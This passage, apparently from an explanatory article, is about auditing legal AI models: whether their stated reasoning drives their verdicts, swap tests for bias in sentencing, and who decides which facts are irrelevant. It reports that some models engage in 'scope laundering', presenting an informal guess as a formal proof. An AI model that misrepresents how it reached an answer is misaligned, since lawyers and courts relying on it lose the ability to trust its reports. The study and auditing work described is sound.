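The expert's description improved the reasoning but not the predictions, which were no better than always answering "violation". The first prompt's advantage came from a single case. Across all graded answers, the correlation between reasoning quality and a correct prediction was only 0.08.

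This could mean that the written reasoning had little to do with the prediction. But with 22 cases and ratings mostly near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The court also had information that the model lacked. In one case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court knew that the parties agreed the restriction had a legal basis, but the model had only the facts, and its reasoning wrongly treated that basis as doubtful.

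*COURTREASONER* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) set AI research agents the harder task of writing the whole reasoning section for one side of a US court case, given the case's background. Lawyers and paralegals judged whether the citations were relevant, whether the agent had identified the conditions of each legal rule and whether the argument followed. More than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

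The researchers also deleted facts to see whether the agents could adapt. With all the facts, GPT-4o Deep Research scored 3.08 out of 4 for the validity of its arguments. Its score fell to 2.65 without the most important fact and to 2.69 without the least important one. If the missing fact had caused the drop, deleting the least important fact should have lowered the score less. In these tests, the researchers also told the agent not to reuse the court's own method, which may have made the task harder regardless of which fact was missing. With only 15 examples for each deletion, the test can't show which facts the agent relied on.

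### Whether the stated reasons matter

Grading a written argument doesn't reveal whether the argument led to the answer. Wang and colleagues examined this in five language models, using clauses from confidentiality agreements. The models had to decide whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it or left it open. In one version, a model translated the text into formal logic and then reported the result of reasoning with the formulas. The researchers gave the same formulas to a solver, a program that follows the logic exactly.

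For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 83.0%, while the solver reached only 74.5% with Claude's formulas. But all five models sometimes reported a definite result when the formulas left the question open. The researchers call this "scope laundering", because it makes an informal guess look like a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Without its invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. A test that scored only the answers would have rated the models' guesses above the solver's calculation.

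Another test changes the law the model is supposed to apply. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case the same but asked about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights, area of US law or contract obligation. The seven models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the court cases and 43.3% to 50.0% of the contracts.

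An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. For contracts, the researchers therefore also looked at the 12 cases per model where the correct answers differed. A model that always applied the right obligation would change its verdict in all 12, but the models changed theirs in only 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases. The samples are small, so these percentages are only rough estimates. The study comes from a company, Lexsi Labs.

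Sadhu and colleagues also used a probe to decode the likely verdict from inside the models at the end of each sentence. On the human rights cases, no model settled on a verdict before it first named the law. This result offers little reassurance, because the models usually named the law in their opening sentence, as the prompt told them to, so the probe had almost no chance of finding an earlier decision. The behavioural swap was more informative than the probe.

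An explanation can also describe the model well but fail to persuade a lawyer. Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict violations of human rights and extracted the passages that most affected its predictions. The passages scored well on faithfulness, which the researchers measured by keeping only those passages in the model's input or removing them from it. But the model's "reasons" differed substantially from those of legal experts. The expert review covered only ten cases, with one expert choosing passages and another evaluating them, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

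### Confirming a suspected bias

In the robbery case, SaulLM's answer changed with the victim's occupation. An auditor can test whether this is a general bias by changing the victim's occupation in many other cases.

Suppose the auditor takes 500 new robbery cases and writes two versions of each, one in which the victim is a judge and one in which he is a volunteer. The auditor removes any other detail that would conflict with the new job, such as a walk home from the courthouse, and leaves everything else alone. The invented results are:

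| | Correct for the volunteer | Wrong for the volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct for the judge | 450 | 22 |
| Wrong for the judge | 8 | 20 |

Only the 30 cases with one right and one wrong answer provide evidence of bias. If the occupation had no consistent effect, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either victim. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would then occur about 1.6% of the time. The model is wrong in 8.4% of the volunteers' cases and 5.6% of the judges', a difference of 2.8 percentage points.

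If the split were 15 to 15, the model would still give inconsistent answers in 6% of cases, but it wouldn't favour judges overall.

The auditor also needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers after harmless rewording. When Sadhu and colleagues rephrased a question without changing its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts changed. The auditor could make a third version of each robbery case with a trivial edit, such as a different street name. If the trivial edit changes as many answers as changing the occupation does, the model is unstable, and the occupation itself may have no effect.

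Testing many occupations raises the risk of a false alarm. Five occupations make ten pairs, so a common correction would require a probability below 0.5% for each pair, and the result above would miss that threshold. The auditor should choose the pair in advance or repeat the test on fresh cases. If none of the 500 answers changes, the zero-failure bound limits the share of similar cases whose answers would change to about 0.6%, provided the auditor drew the cases at random.

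Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. Starting from 1,100 Chinese judgments, they changed one fact at a time and produced 177,100 versions. The facts covered 65 characteristics of the people, the crime and the procedure, and the researchers asked 16 language models for a sentence in each version. They then estimated the effect of each characteristic with

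ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ α_j · Treated_j + Σ β_i · ID_i + ε

The sentence is in months, γ is a constant, and ε is unexplained variation. Treated_j is 1 if the case has the changed fact j and 0 otherwise, so α_j measures that fact's effect. The ID terms give every case its own starting level, so the formula compares versions of the same case. If α_j were 0.05, a 36-month sentence would become about two months longer. The formula can therefore reveal a bias that affects the length of the sentence but never changes the charge.

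Hu and colleagues found inconsistency and bias across the models. Models with more accurate predictions tended to be more biased, possibly because a model trained on human judgments learns the biases in them along with the law. A developer therefore can't use a high accuracy score as evidence that a model treats people equally.

Without the control, the swap test on all 500 cases takes 1,000 model runs, slightly fewer than decomposing a single case. The swap test can compare the log-odds of the charge as well as the answer, so the auditor doesn't need a decomposition to measure small influences.

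The decomposition mainly helps by pointing engineers to the victim's job as a possible source of bias when nobody has yet thought to check it. After the swap test confirms a bias, they can also use the interactions to look for its cause.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Both the interaction audit and the swap test need someone to decide that a fact shouldn't matter. Occupation can be central to a bribery charge, so Hu and colleagues left out cases of accepting bribes when they tested the defendant's occupation.

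The date and place matter too. Linna and Linna point out that a court must apply the law in force at the time of the events, and that special rules may apply to employees or consumers. Some laws also use deliberately open terms such as "reasonable", which leave the judge to decide which facts count, so no list of irrelevant phrases can settle that in advance.

A fact can also matter only in combination with others, which a label on each phrase can't capture. In the study *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), experts marking the reasons in human rights cases were told to look at how the facts and laws fit together.

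Experts often need practice before they apply the same standard. The four legal experts who wrote the evaluation guidelines for Namazov and colleagues worked through 12 pilot cases first. In the contract study, two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels. They disagreed mostly about whether a clause implied a statement or left it open, and a logician settled those cases. A practising lawyer might have decided some of them differently, because lawyers routinely accept assumptions that a contract doesn't state.

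Even the recorded outcomes can be wrong. Namazov and colleagues checked an older collection of human rights cases and found that, of the 3,549 training cases listed as having no violation, the court had ruled that there was no violation in only 652. In most of the others, it had rejected the application without deciding whether anyone's rights were violated. A model could score well on such data by learning a distinction that has little to do with human rights.

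The developer shouldn't have the final say on the labels, because generous labels make its model look better. For a court tool, legal experts from the jurisdiction could write them for a particular offence and date, with both prosecutors and defence lawyers involved. Where the law clearly prohibits a ground, such as ethnicity, the court can set a strict limit for the swap test.

Recalculating the result under each expert's labels also shows which disagreements are worth resolving. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for contracts, where a program would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that changes the answer and ask a lawyer whether to accept them. An auditor could do the same with disputed labels. The experts can leave open whether a quarrel counts as relevant if the model passes either way, but if the result depends on it, the court that will use the tool should decide.
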